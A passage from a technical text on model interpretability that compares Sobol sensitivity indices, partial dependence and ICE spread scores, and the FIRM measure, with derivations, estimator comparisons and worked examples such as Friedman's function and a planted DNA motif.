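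Computing a PD curve for each of the 10 features, on a grid of 100 values over 1,000 rows, takes $10 \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$ calls, about 83 times as many. The extra calls give the shape of each main effect, with each point averaged over 1,000 predictions, but the variance of the curves gives only first-order indices. A coarser grid of 20 values over 200 rows would need 40,000 calls. The number of calls hardly matters for a small regression model that can predict a million rows quickly, but it can make a method infeasible for a simulation that takes minutes per run or a commercial model that charges for each query.

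Second-order (pairwise) indices require more model calls. In an example with three features, Puy and colleagues used a design that also includes the opposite hybrids, with one column from $A$ and the rest from $B$. First-order and total indices alone would have needed 8 calls per row, and the three second-order indices raised this to 14. With 8,192 rows, the whole analysis took 114,688 calls.

The number of model runs also grows with the number of features, even if most of them turn out not to matter. *Look at the Variance!* by Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) limits the number of features for image classifiers by treating regions of an image, rather than single pixels, as features. Their program fades each region by a random amount, records the classifier's score, and estimates total indices with Jansen's formula. It draws the amounts independently, so the features are independent. The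 method gave explanations as good as or better than the best existing ones with at most half as many calls to the network.

### Sampling error and negative indices

The true $S_j$ can't be negative, but its estimate is an average of positive and negative products, so it can easily fall below zero by chance when the true value is near zero. In their three-feature example, a model of population growth, Puy and colleagues estimated one second-order index at −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.024 to 0.015, which is consistent with zero. A strongly negative index, like the −0.4 above, means that the sample is too small or the formula is unsuitable.

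One cause is a nonzero mean prediction, which we can fix by subtracting the mean from all predictions beforehand. If our model returned the same predictions plus 100, the true indices would not change, but the estimate $\hat S_3$ would jump from −0.4 to 39.6. The hybrid predictions for $X_3$ are on average 2 higher than those for $A$ by chance, and the formula would multiply this difference by about 100. Jansen's formula for the total index uses only differences between predictions, so adding a constant has no effect on it. It averages squares, so the estimate can't be negative, although it can exceed 1.

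The bootstrap shows how much the estimates might vary, without any new model calls. A program draws $N$ row numbers at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the indices from those rows of $A$, $B$ and all the hybrids together. It does this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the spread of the results. Puy and colleagues applied this to a test function with eight features and 1,024 rows, which took 10,240 model calls. They estimated the leading feature's first-order index at 0.724, with a 95% interval from 0.584 to 0.854, and its total index at 0.799, with an interval from 0.728 to 0.868. The exact values are 0.716 and 0.787. For the third feature, they estimated a first-order index of 0.025 (−0.005 to 0.054) and a total index of 0.035 (0.030 to 0.039). The total index had the narrower interval for both features, and the leading feature's first-order interval was 0.27 wide.

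Quasi-random sampling can reduce the error for the same number of model calls. Independent random points leave gaps and clusters. A quasi-random sequence, such as the one Sobol' devised, places each new point with regard to the earlier ones (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026, *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*), so it covers the space more evenly. The program generates $N$ points, each with $2d$ coordinates between 0 and 1, and uses the first $d$ coordinates for $A$ and the last $d$ for $B$ so that $A$ and $B$ differ. It then converts each coordinate to the distribution of its feature.

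Even so, the first points of the sequence can cause problems. In a five-row example from Puy and colleagues, the first three rows of $A$ and $B$ are identical, so the hybrid rows equal the rows of $A$ and add nothing to the total index. Randomly scrambling the sequence avoids this. Puy and colleagues recommend quasi-random points when the function's behaviour is unknown, but note that plain random points may do better when large interactions matter. The bootstrap is also less reliable with quasi-random points, because it treats the rows as independent draws.

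### Comparing the estimators

Several other formulas estimate the same indices from similar designs, and their accuracy differs a lot. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested eight formulas for the total index on thousands of randomly generated functions, with 3 to 100 features and mostly no more than 1,000 calls. They scored each formula by the correlation between its estimated ranking of the features and the true ranking. Jansen's formula and three others had median correlations of about 0.9. Three more, including the original formula of Homma and Saltelli, had medians of about 0.35, and the last about 0.2. Jansen's formula did well even with 2 to 20 calls per feature. The true rankings were themselves estimated with Jansen's formula on a larger sample, which might favour it slightly, but hardly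 enough to explain such a gap.

The best estimator for a first-order index depends on the size of the index. In July 2026, Zhang and Chen compared six estimators on the Ishigami function, two versions of another test function, and a model of rainfall and river flow, using 5,000 to 1,000,000 model calls. The classical pick-freeze estimator, which subtracts the squared mean from the average product of paired predictions, did best for indices above 0.4 but poorly for small ones, because it then subtracts two nearly equal numbers. An estimator by Owen, which multiplies two differences between predictions and so needs four predictions per row, did best for indices below 0.1. For an index of unknown size, they recommend a corrected version of the double loop, which estimates the overall mean from a separate sample and cancels most of the bias.

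With 100 times as many calls, the typical error falls by a factor of 10 for most of these estimators, but only by about 4.6 for the plain double loop. The ranking changed when Zhang and Chen used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each feature's range into as many equally likely slices as there are rows and puts one row in each slice. The plain double loop then became the most reliable method overall, while the corrected version's error stopped shrinking because the dependence between rows invalidated its bias correction. An analyst therefore has to choose the formula and the sampling method together.

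### Estimates from an existing dataset

Sometimes we have only a table of feature values and predictions, perhaps because the model is no longer available. We can't run the model on hybrid rows, but we can look for rows in the table that are already similar.

The simplest approach is binning. We sort the rows by $X_j$, divide them into bins, and compute the mean prediction in each bin. The variance of these means divided by the total variance estimates the first-order index. Wide bins blur the main effect, while narrow ones contain few rows and have noisy means, as in the double loop. With 1,000 rows in 30 bins, a feature that has no effect would still get an estimated index of about 0.03.

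Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, avoid choosing bins by adapting a rank correlation coefficient from the statistician Sourav Chatterjee. We sort the $n$ rows by $X_j$ and call the predictions in that order $f_{(1)}, \dots, f_{(n)}$. The estimate is

$$\hat S_j = \frac{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{(i)} f_{(i+1)} - \bar f^{\,2}}{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}} f(X)},$$

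where $\bar f$ is the mean prediction and the last row is paired with the first. Neighbours in this order have almost the same $X_j$, while their other features are unrelated if the features are independent. They therefore serve as an approximate pick-freeze pair.

Sorting the same rows again for each feature gives all the first-order indices from one sample. With 99 features and 1,000 calls, by contrast, pick-freeze has only 10 rows per matrix. On a test function with six features and 700 calls, Gamboa and colleagues found that sorting estimated the first feature's index with a mean squared error of 0.0010, compared with 0.0096 for pick-freeze (typical errors of about 0.03 and 0.10). Their theorem on the size of the error requires a smooth function, so it doesn't cover the step-like predictions of a random forest, but the method can still be applied to one.

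Total indices are harder to estimate, because we need rows that nearly match on every feature except $X_j$. Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects and adaptation to unknown input distribution*, find these rows with a nearest-neighbour search. For each row, we take its nearest neighbours in the features other than $X_j$ and compute the variance of their predictions. The average of these variances estimates $E[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})]$, the numerator of the total index. A similar calculation with neighbours in $X_j$ alone gives the first-order index.

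Rows with many features rarely have close neighbours. If the neighbours also differ in other features that matter, the method attributes the resulting variation to $X_j$ and tends to overestimate its total index. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, 2026) attribute the failure of a related method to this problem and describe existing methods as suited to fewer than about 10 features. Using measured outcomes instead of predictions causes a similar error, because neighbours then also differ by random noise.

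With enough data, we can also fit a model and query it, as Vannucci does. We can then use hybrids again, and so estimate total indices, but any error in the fit carries over to the indices.

### Models with closed-form indices

For some models, we can calculate the indices from the coefficients without sampling. In $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, for example, $X_1$ and $X_2X_3$ are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so the indices are the squared coefficients, 1 and 4, divided by their sum, which gives 0.2 and 0.8.

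A polynomial chaos expansion writes the whole model as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the distribution of the features. To get $S_j$, we add up the squared coefficients of the terms that contain only $X_j$, each multiplied by its polynomial's mean square, and divide by the same sum over all non-constant terms. For $T_j$, the numerator includes every term that contains $X_j$. With polynomials up to degree five, the number of terms grows from 126 for 4 features to 3,003 for 10.

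*From Heat Stress to Perception* (Hammoud, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted such expansions to three standard measures of heat stress, as functions of temperature, humidity, wind and radiation. The expansions reproduced the measures with a relative error of 0.5%.

Gaussian process models can also have closed-form indices. They predict by comparing a new row with the training rows through a similarity function called a kernel. A kernel can be a sum of parts for single features, pairs and larger sets, but without constraints the larger parts can absorb the main effects. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, prevent this by requiring every part to average to zero over each of its features. This condition defines the functional ANOVA, so for independent features the parts of the fitted model are its main effects and interactions, and their variances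 have exact formulas. On a dataset with eight features, two main effects and one pairwise interaction accounted for over 99% of the variance, whereas an earlier model without the constraint had seemed to need an interaction among all eight.

If the polynomial or Gaussian process is the model we want to explain, these indices are exact for the chosen feature distribution. If it is a surrogate, a stand-in for another model, we have exact indices for the wrong function. We can bound the resulting error. Let $g$ be the surrogate, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be its mean squared error as a fraction of the variance of $f$. Averaging over the other features can't increase the mean squared difference between two functions, so

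$$\left| \sqrt{S_j} - \sqrt{\tilde S_j} \right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\tilde S_j$ is the variance of the surrogate's main effect divided by the variance of $f$. The same bound holds for total indices. If the surrogate leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. A feature that the original model ignores can then get an index of at most 0.01, but a true index of 0.5 could come out anywhere between 0.37 and 0.65 in the worst case. We can estimate $\varepsilon$ by querying both models on new rows from the distribution used for the indices. Drawing more rows makes that estimate more precise, but only a better surrogate reduces the error itself.

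## What does the spread of a partial dependence curve measure?

Many analysts plot a model's PD curves before they compute any importance scores, because the curves show whether the prediction rises, falls or levels off as a feature increases. If the model ignores a feature, the PD curve for that feature is flat. Greenwell and colleagues therefore score a feature's importance by how far its PD curve is from flat. For numeric features they use the standard deviation of the curve, which we call the PD spread. When the features are independent, the PD spread measures a feature's main effect in the units of the prediction. It misses interactions, and the usual default formulas can distort even the main effect.

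### From a curve to a score

To score a feature $X_j$, a program computes the PD curve at the $k$ distinct values $t_1, \dots, t_k$ that the feature takes in the training data. For a numeric feature, the score is the sample standard deviation of the curve's $k$ heights:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[ \mathrm{PD}_j(t_i) - \overline{\mathrm{PD}}_j \right]^2},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{PD}}_j$ is their plain mean. In the rent example, the PD curve for the number of rooms has heights 6, 8 and 10, so its PD spread is 2, or 200 euros a month.

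For a categorical feature, such as a flat's neighbourhood, the score is a quarter of the curve's range:

$$I_j = \frac{\max_i \mathrm{PD}_j(t_i) - \min_i \mathrm{PD}_j(t_i)}{4}.$$

### The link to the first-order index

When the features are independent, the PD curve equals the group mean $E[f(X) \mid X_j = t]$. Let $p_i$ be the share of cases in which $X_j = t_i$. If we weight each point of the curve by $p_i$, its mean is the overall mean prediction $f_0$, and its variance is

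$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \left[ \mathrm{PD}_j(t_i) - f_0 \right]^2 = \operatorname{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_j]) = V_j.$$

Dividing $V_j$ by $\operatorname{Var} f(X)$ gives the first-order index $S_j$. The weighted PD spread is $\sqrt{V_j}$, the standard deviation of the main effect, so it ranks features in the same order as $S_j$.

Greenwell and colleagues' formula gives each distinct value equal weight instead. This makes almost no difference for a feature whose values never repeat, because each value then has the same share of the rows. It can matter a lot for counts, rounded numbers and features that are usually zero.

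In practice, we average over a sample of $n$ rows, which adds noise to the curve. The double loop from the previous section draws new rows for each value of $X_j$ and overestimates $S_j$ by $(1 - S_j)/n$ on average. A PD curve uses the same rows at every value, so the main effects of the other features move the whole curve up or down without changing its spread. The noise adds to the spread only through interactions with $X_j$, and the average overestimate is $(T_j - S_j)/n$, which is zero for an additive model.

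### What the default formulas do

Suppose a lender's model uses the number of loans on which a customer has defaulted, from 0 to 10. In the data, 99% of customers have no defaults, and each number from 1 to 10 occurs in 0.1% of the rows. The PD curve starts at 0 and rises by one point per default. Its PD spread is 3.32 with equal weights and 0.62 when each value is weighted by how often it occurs, so equal weights inflate the variance by a factor of 29. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* lists equal weighting as a drawback of the measure, since a value that occurs in one row counts as much as a value that occurs in many.

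The range is divided by four for categorical features because about 95% of values in a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so a range that covers most of the data is about four standard deviations wide. But the PD curve of a yes-or-no feature has only two heights. If they differ by $r$, and a share $p$ of the rows has one of the two values, the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With an even split this is $r/2$, twice the score of $r/4$. The score equals the standard deviation only if the rarer value occurs in about 6.7% of the rows. If the rarer value occurs in 1% of the rows, the score is about 2.5 times too high.

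The score also depends on how the table stores the feature. If the table stores yes and no as 1 and 0, a program may apply the formula for numeric features, which gives $r/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71r$. This is almost three times the score of the same feature stored as a category.

Together, the two default formulas can reverse a ranking. Suppose the lender's model also has a categorical yes-or-no feature, split evenly among the customers, that changes the mean prediction by 2 points. Its weighted standard deviation is 1, compared with 0.62 for past defaults, so it has the larger main effect. The default formulas instead give it 0.5 and past defaults 3.32.

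Both formulas are still the defaults in the R package vip, according to its manual, *Variable Importance Plots* (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2026). The package calls the method "firm", although FIRM originally used conditional averages. The Python library Alibi also uses a feature's unique values by default, but the user can ask for equally spaced points if there are too many unique values (Alibi, *Partial Dependence Variance*). Equal spacing doesn't reflect how common the values are either. For example, if a few customers earn millions, most points on an evenly spaced income grid fall at incomes that almost no customer has. A grid of quantiles taken over all rows, repeated values included, comes close to the correct weights. The weighted standard deviation is also easy to compute by hand from the curve and a count of the rows at each value.

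Equal weights can make sense if we care about the model's response across the whole range. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* calls the unweighted score "impact" and the weighted one "importance". In its example of bulldozer auctions, a dealer may want to know how the price keeps falling as a machine gets older, even though most sales are of new machines. For numeric features, both scores use the average height of the curve above its leftmost point instead of the standard deviation, which squares distances and so reacts more strongly to a spike in the curve.

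Greenwell and colleagues also worried that outliers could cause spikes in the curve, so they suggested the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the curve's heights from their median. A few extreme points have little effect on this measure, but it is zero for any curve that is flat over more than half of its grid, even if the curve rises steeply elsewhere. It also has no link to the first-order index.

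### The original experiments

Greenwell and colleagues began with a linear model. They simulated 1,000 rows from $Y = 1 + 3X_1 - 5X_2$ plus a little noise, with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The PD curves are straight lines with slopes 3 and $-5$, so the correct scores are their standard deviations, $3/\sqrt{12} = 0.87$ for $X_1$ and $5/\sqrt{12} = 1.44$ for $X_2$, in the ratio 1.67. The estimated scores were 0.90 and 1.48, in the ratio 1.65. The paper swaps the labels on the two estimates, but its ratio is correct.

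Analysts often rank the features of a linear model by the size of the $t$-statistic, which is a coefficient divided by its standard error. Greenwell and colleagues show that this agrees with the PD spread when the features are independent and uniform over the same range. In large samples, the agreement holds for independent features with any distributions, provided we weight the PD curve by the rows. The standard error of the coefficient $\beta_j$ is then about $\sigma / (\sqrt{n} \, \operatorname{SD}(X_j))$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so

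$$|t_j| \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} \, |\beta_j| \operatorname{SD}(X_j),$$

and $|\beta_j| \operatorname{SD}(X_j)$ is the weighted PD spread. The two scores still mean different things. With four times as many rows, the $t$-statistic doubles, because we have more evidence that the coefficient isn't zero. The PD spread stays the same, because the effect is no larger.

The next test used a function that Friedman devised in 1991:

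$$Y = 10 X_4 + 5 X_5 + 20 \left(X_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 10 \sin(\pi X_1 X_2) + \text{noise}.$$

The data had 500 rows and ten independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1. Five of the features have no effect on $Y$. Greenwell and colleagues fitted a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units, which reached a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.94. They compared the PD spread with two older scores, by Garson and by Olden, that use the network's connection weights. Garson's score ranked the irrelevant $X_8$ above $X_5$, and Olden's ranked the irrelevant $X_{10}$ above $X_2$. The PD spread ranked all five features that affect $Y$ above the five irrelevant ones.

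The PD spread can also recover the sizes of the effects fairly well. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) computed it for Friedman's function itself, with a minus sign before $5X_5$ that doesn't affect the score. In *Variable Importance Plots*, Greenwell and Boehmke (2020) computed it for a projection pursuit regression fitted to 500 noisy rows. This type of model is a sum of smooth curves that each depend on a weighted sum of the features.

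| PD spread | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | $X_5$ | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's function | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.51 | 2.91 | 1.45 | 0 |
| Fitted model | 2.04 | 2.05 | 1.38 | 2.93 | 1.53 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

The fitted model reverses the order of $X_3$ and $X_5$, whose true scores are close. The irrelevant features get small positive scores, because a standard deviation can't be negative and the model has fitted some of the noise. There is no fixed threshold below which a score counts as zero.

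Friedman's function is a fairly easy test for the PD spread. Its only interaction, between $X_1$ and $X_2$, accounts for about 8% of the variance, and both features also have large main effects.

Greenwell and colleagues then tested the PD spread on real data, where the correct scores are unknown. They trained a boosted tree model on 1,460 house sales in Ames, Iowa, to predict the logarithm of the price. Overall quality, neighbourhood and living area were the top three features by both PD spread and the model's built-in importance score. Neighbourhood and living area swapped places between the two rankings, but this is hard to interpret because neighbourhood is categorical and living area is numeric, so their PD scores came from different formulas.

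The last test used NASA wind-tunnel measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. An automated system combined neural networks, tree ensembles and a linear model into one predictor, with a cross-validated $R^2$ of about 0.96. The PD spread was 5.48 decibels for sound frequency, 3.34 for the thickness of the air layer slowed by the wing's surface, 1.42 for the wing's chord length, 1.12 for air speed and 0.49 for the wing's angle. The test shows that the method works on a complicated model and gives plausible results, but not whether its ranking of the features is right.

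### A flat curve can hide large effects

The PD spread fails most clearly when a feature raises some predictions and lowers others. Goldstein and colleagues illustrated this with

$$Y = 0.2 X_1 - 5 X_2 + 10 X_2 \, \mathbf{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

where the features are independent and uniform between $-1$ and 1, and $\mathbf{1}[X_3 \ge 0]$ is 1 if $X_3$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The slope for $X_2$ is $-5$ in half of the cases and $+5$ in the other half, so the average slope is zero. They fitted boosted trees to 1,000 rows from this process. The PD curve for $X_2$ was nearly flat, while the ICE curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling. An analyst who saw only the PD spread would conclude that $X_2$ hardly matters, although $X_2$ and $X_3$ together produce almost all the variation in the predictions.

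This also happens with real data, though less dramatically. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the median house price in districts of Boston. The PD curve for the age of the houses was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. But the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts where houses had many rooms and fall where they had few. The effect of changing the age differed between districts by up to about 14% of the range of observed prices.

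### Averaging the spread of ICE curves

We can avoid this cancellation by computing the standard deviation of each row's ICE curve and then taking the mean over the rows. Rising and falling curves both add to this mean. This method needs no extra model calls, because a PD curve already requires the predictions from all the ICE curves.

The vip package has offered this since at least 2020, when Greenwell and Boehmke wrote that using ICE curves is probably always the safest choice. It is still an option rather than the default. In December 2025, Palar and colleagues proposed the same mean as a new score, and added the standard deviation of the ICE spreads across rows, which shows how much the size of a feature's effect varies. They tested both on the function without noise from Goldstein and colleagues:

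| | PD spread | Mean ICE spread | SD of ICE spreads | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0 | 0.003 |
| $X_2$ | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0 | 0.997 |
| $X_3$ | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 | 0.998 |

The PD spread ranks the least important feature first. The mean ICE spread ranks it last, as the total index does.

The correction was smaller in their three case studies. For Friedman's function, it raised the scores of $X_1$ and $X_2$ from 2.18 to about 2.42 and left the other three unchanged. The ranking stayed essentially the same.

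Their second case was the bending load at the base of an offshore wind turbine's tower. They fitted a polynomial chaos expansion to 2,000 simulations, and it had an $R^2$ of 0.97 on 500 others. Both scores ranked wind speed first, then wind direction, then wave height. The ICE spreads varied most for wind direction and wave height, because waves had a stronger effect on the load at high values of wind direction.

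The third case was predicting the drag on an aircraft wing section from the angle at which it meets the air and eight numbers that describe its shape. The data came from 6,600 simulations of 510 existing wing shapes, and a polynomial model reached an $R^2$ of 0.994 on 600 test cases. The PD spread and the mean ICE spread agreed on the top four features, which were the angle and three numbers for the upper surface. They differed more for the lower-surface numbers. Raising one of these increased drag at positive angles and tended to reduce it at smaller ones, which made the PD curve nearly flat. The scores treat all nine features as independent, although the upper and lower surfaces of real wings probably vary together.

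Palar and colleagues also correlate each ICE curve with the PD curve to see whether an interaction changes the direction or shape of an effect. In the turbine model, these correlations varied most for the platform's direction, which hardly affected the load, so they are only informative for features that matter. The method also requires a PD curve that isn't flat, so they don't use it when the PD spread is below 0.5% of the mean ICE spread, which is when the cancellation is most severe.

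### How the ICE spread relates to Sobol indices

Under independence, the mean ICE spread lies between the square roots of the first-order and total effects. Let $s_j(X_{-j})$ be the standard deviation of the ICE curve for a row with other features $X_{-j}$, weighted by the distribution of $X_j$. Then

$$\operatorname{SD}(\mathrm{PD}_j) \;\le\; E[s_j(X_{-j})] \;\le\; \sqrt{E[s_j(X_{-j})^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{T_j \operatorname{Var} f(X)}.$$

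The first inequality holds because the PD curve is the average of the ICE curves, and the standard deviation of an average of curves is at most the average of their standard deviations. To see this, take two curves with standard deviations $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum is $a^2 + b^2 + 2\rho ab$. Since $\rho$ is at most 1, this is at most $(a+b)^2$, so the standard deviation of the sum is at most $a + b$. The same bound holds for the sum of any number of curves, and dividing by that number gives the bound for their average.

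Palar and colleagues proved this inequality for functions that are finite sums of products, where each product multiplies a function of $X_j$ by a function of the other features. These include all polynomials. They left the general case, which includes deep neural networks, as a conjecture. The argument above covers any function with finite variance and doesn't require independent features. It also works with equal weights, as long as the PD and ICE curves use the same weights.

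The second inequality follows from the fact that the variance of $s_j$ across rows can't be negative, since

$$E[s_j^2] = (E[s_j])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(s_j).$$

The final equality requires independence. Under independence, $s_j(X_{-j})^2$ is the variance of the predictions when we know every feature except $X_j$, and its average is the numerator of the total index.

For $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ with independent normal features of mean 0 and variance 1, the PD spread of $X_2$ is 0. Each of its ICE curves is a straight line with slope $2X_3$ and standard deviation $2|X_3|$. The mean of $|X_3|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, so the mean ICE spread is about 1.60. The square root of the unnormalised total effect of $X_2$ is 2. If the features are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability instead, the Sobol indices don't change, but every ICE curve has a standard deviation of 2, so the mean ICE spread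 rises to 2.

The equation for $E[s_j^2]$ also means that the two ICE scores together determine the total index. For $X_1$ in Friedman's function, the mean ICE spread is 2.415 and the standard deviation of the spreads is 0.856. The sum of their squares, 6.56, divided by the variance of the predictions, about 24.3, is 0.27. This is close to the total index of 0.272 that Palar and colleagues report.

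This explains why the mean ICE spread ranked $X_2$ above $X_3$ in the table above, even though their total indices are nearly equal. The effect of $X_2$ has the same size in every row, while the effect of $X_3$ depends on $X_2$ and is sometimes close to zero. For a given total index, the mean ICE spread is lower when the effect is concentrated in fewer rows. We might prefer the total index if we care about features that have a very large effect on a few people.

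Neither ICE score can rule out interactions by itself. $X_2$ in the table has a strong interaction, but its ICE curves all have the same spread. Palar and colleagues also suggest that a feature has no interactions if its PD spread equals its mean ICE spread, but the measles model is a counterexample. Immunity lowers the predicted risk by 0.87 for exposed people and doesn't change it for unexposed people. The ICE curves have standard deviations of 0.435 and 0, so their mean is 0.2175, which is also the PD spread. Yet the interaction accounts for 32% of the variance. The PD spread equals the mean ICE spread because immunity never raises the risk, so no opposing effects cancel when the curves are averaged.

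If the inputs are independent, comparing the PD spread with the root mean square of the ICE spreads is a reliable check for interactions. These are $\sqrt{V_j}$ and $\sqrt{T_j \operatorname{Var} f(X)}$, so they are equal only if $X_j$ has no interactions. For immunity, they are 0.2175 and 0.308. An analyst who has already computed the ICE curves can therefore estimate both the first-order and total Sobol indices from them without calling the model again.

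## What does the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) measure?

FIRM, like the PD spread, is the standard deviation of a curve of mean predictions, but it uses conditional instead of marginal averaging. The curve consists of the group means from the law of total variance, which Zien and colleagues call the conditional expected score:

$$q_j(t) = E[f(X) \mid X_j = t].$$

FIRM is the standard deviation of this score over the distribution of the feature:

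$$Q_j = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\big(q_j(X_j)\big)}.$$

In the rent example, the group means for one, two and three rooms are 7, 8 and 7, so the FIRM of the number of rooms is 0.47, or about 47 euros a month. The weighted PD spread is 1.63, more than three times as large.

### A first-order index for any distribution

If we square FIRM and divide by the variance of the predictions, we get the first-order index:

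$$\frac{Q_j^2}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_j])}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)} = S_j.$$

This result holds for FIRM without the assumption of independent features that we needed for the PD spread, because both sides contain the same conditional mean. By the law of total variance, the ratio lies between 0 and 1 for any distribution of the features. But if the features are correlated, the ratios no longer measure separate parts of the variance and can add up to more than 1.

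Multiplying a model's scores by ten also multiplies its FIRM values by ten. Zien and colleagues therefore recommend dividing FIRM by the standard deviation of the predictions before comparing models. This gives $\sqrt{S_j}$, although their paper doesn't mention Sobol'.

They also wanted a score that doesn't depend on a feature's units. The weight of income in a linear model shrinks by a factor of 100 if we convert euros to cents, even though the predictions stay the same. They proved that FIRM avoids this problem in several special cases, but it does so in general, because changing the units doesn't affect which customers have the same income.

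### Origins in DNA analysis

FIRM grew out of a method for analysing DNA. Support vector machines (SVMs), a family of classifiers, were often the most accurate way to recognise signals in DNA, but *POIMs* (Sonnenburg, Zien and colleagues, 2008) noted that people found the SVMs' decision rules very hard to understand. *ML2Motif* explains that these SVMs compare two sequences by counting the substrings that match at the same positions. The resulting score for a sequence is a sum of weights, one for each substring at each position.

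We can list these weights, but they are hard to interpret because substrings overlap. A sequence with GATTACA at position 30 also has GAT at position 30 and TTA at position 32, and each has its own weight. A positional oligomer importance matrix (POIM) takes this into account. An oligomer is a short piece of DNA, and the matrix has one entry for each substring $z$ and position $i$:

$$\mathrm{POIM}(z, i) = E[f(X) \mid z \text{ occurs at } i] - E[f(X)].$$

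For example, suppose a model scores two-letter sequences in which A, C, G and T are equally likely and independent. It gives one point if the first letter is G and one point if the second is A, so the mean score is 0.5. The sequence GA scores 2, so its POIM entry is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, although the model has no separate weight for GA. Sequences that start with G score 1.25 on average, so the entry for G in the first position is 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75.

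### Scoring any function of the input

Zien and colleagues extended this idea from substrings to any numerical function $h(X)$ of the input, such as the product of two features or a yes-or-no feature for whether income exceeds a threshold. FIRM is the standard deviation of $E[f(X) \mid h(X)]$. The model does not have to take $h(X)$ as an input or use it in any way.

This can reveal effects that don't show up in the scores of single features, but only if we think to score the right combination. In the earlier function $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, neither $X_2$ nor $X_3$ has a main effect, so both have a FIRM of zero. If we score the product $X_2X_3$ as a feature, the mean prediction is twice the product, so its FIRM is 2. The square of this FIRM, 4, is 80% of the variance.

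Vidovic, Müller and colleagues (2016) proposed a successor to FIRM in *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms* that can detect features that matter only through interactions. The new measure replaces the shift in the mean with a more general measure of statistical dependence. They tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits, where the most important pixels were those that turn a 3 into an 8. Blurring pixels in order of importance reduced accuracy faster than blurring random ones. This is a modest test because they compared the method only with a random order, not with FIRM.

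### Two-valued features

FIRM has a simple formula when a feature takes only two values, $a$ and $b$, with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the mean predictions in the two groups. The overall mean is $p_a q_a + p_b q_b$, so group $a$ lies $p_b(q_a - q_b)$ from it and group $b$ lies $p_a(q_a - q_b)$ from it on the other side. The variance of the group means is

$$p_a p_b^2 (q_a - q_b)^2 + p_b p_a^2 (q_a - q_b)^2 = p_a p_b (q_a - q_b)^2,$$

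because $p_a + p_b = 1$. Therefore

$$Q = (q_a - q_b)\sqrt{p_a p_b}.$$

Zien and colleagues keep the sign of the difference to show the direction of the effect.

In the DNA example, sequences that start with G score 1.25 on average and all others 0.25, so the FIRM of G is $1 \times \sqrt{3/16} = 0.43$. GA scores 2 and all other sequences 0.4 on average, so the FIRM of GA is $1.6 \times \sqrt{15/256} = 0.39$. FIRM ranks G above GA, while the POIM ranks GA far above G. If a substring has probability $p$, its FIRM is its POIM entry multiplied by $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) With equally likely letters, this factor is 0.58 for a single letter and about 0.008 for seven letters, so the two scores rank substrings of the same length in the same order but can disagree across lengths. A POIM is useful for finding a rare pattern that raises the score a lot when it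 occurs, while FIRM measures how much the pattern contributes to variation across all sequences.

### GATTACA and a Boolean formula

Zien and colleagues tested FIRM on artificial DNA. They generated random sequences and planted the motif GATTACA in half of them, at positions that varied around 35 with a standard deviation of 7. In each planted copy, they replaced one letter with a random one, which left the motif intact about a quarter of the time. They then trained an SVM on 2,500 sequences with a planted copy and 2,500 without.

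FIRM identified GATTACA as the most important seven-letter string at positions between 20 and 50. Strings that differed from it by one letter also scored well above irrelevant strings. The SVM's raw weights did not separate GATTACA from random strings. Because the exact motif was usually damaged, the SVM relied on shorter pieces of it that were still intact. When FIRM conditions on GATTACA being present, all those pieces are present too, and their weights add up, as with G and A above.

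This is a favourable case for FIRM. GATTACA contains GAT, so inserting the whole motif always inserts the piece. Zien and colleagues also generated the sequences themselves, so they knew the distribution of the letters. In most datasets, features are correlated for reasons that may not hold elsewhere, and the analyst has to estimate those correlations.

Their second test used three yes-or-no features and the formula "$x_1$, or neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$", which is false only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. They trained an SVM on all eight possible rows and computed FIRM for single features and for pairs of conditions. They also computed FIRM from the correct labels, without a model.

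We can check the label version by hand, counting true rows as $+1$ and false rows as $-1$. The combination "$x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$" occurs in a quarter of the rows. The mean label is $-1$ in those rows and $+1$ in the others, so the combination's FIRM is $-2 \times \sqrt{3/16} \approx -0.87$. Its square, 0.75, equals the entire variance of the labels because the combination determines the label. The FIRM is 0.5 for $x_1$, $-0.5$ for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$.

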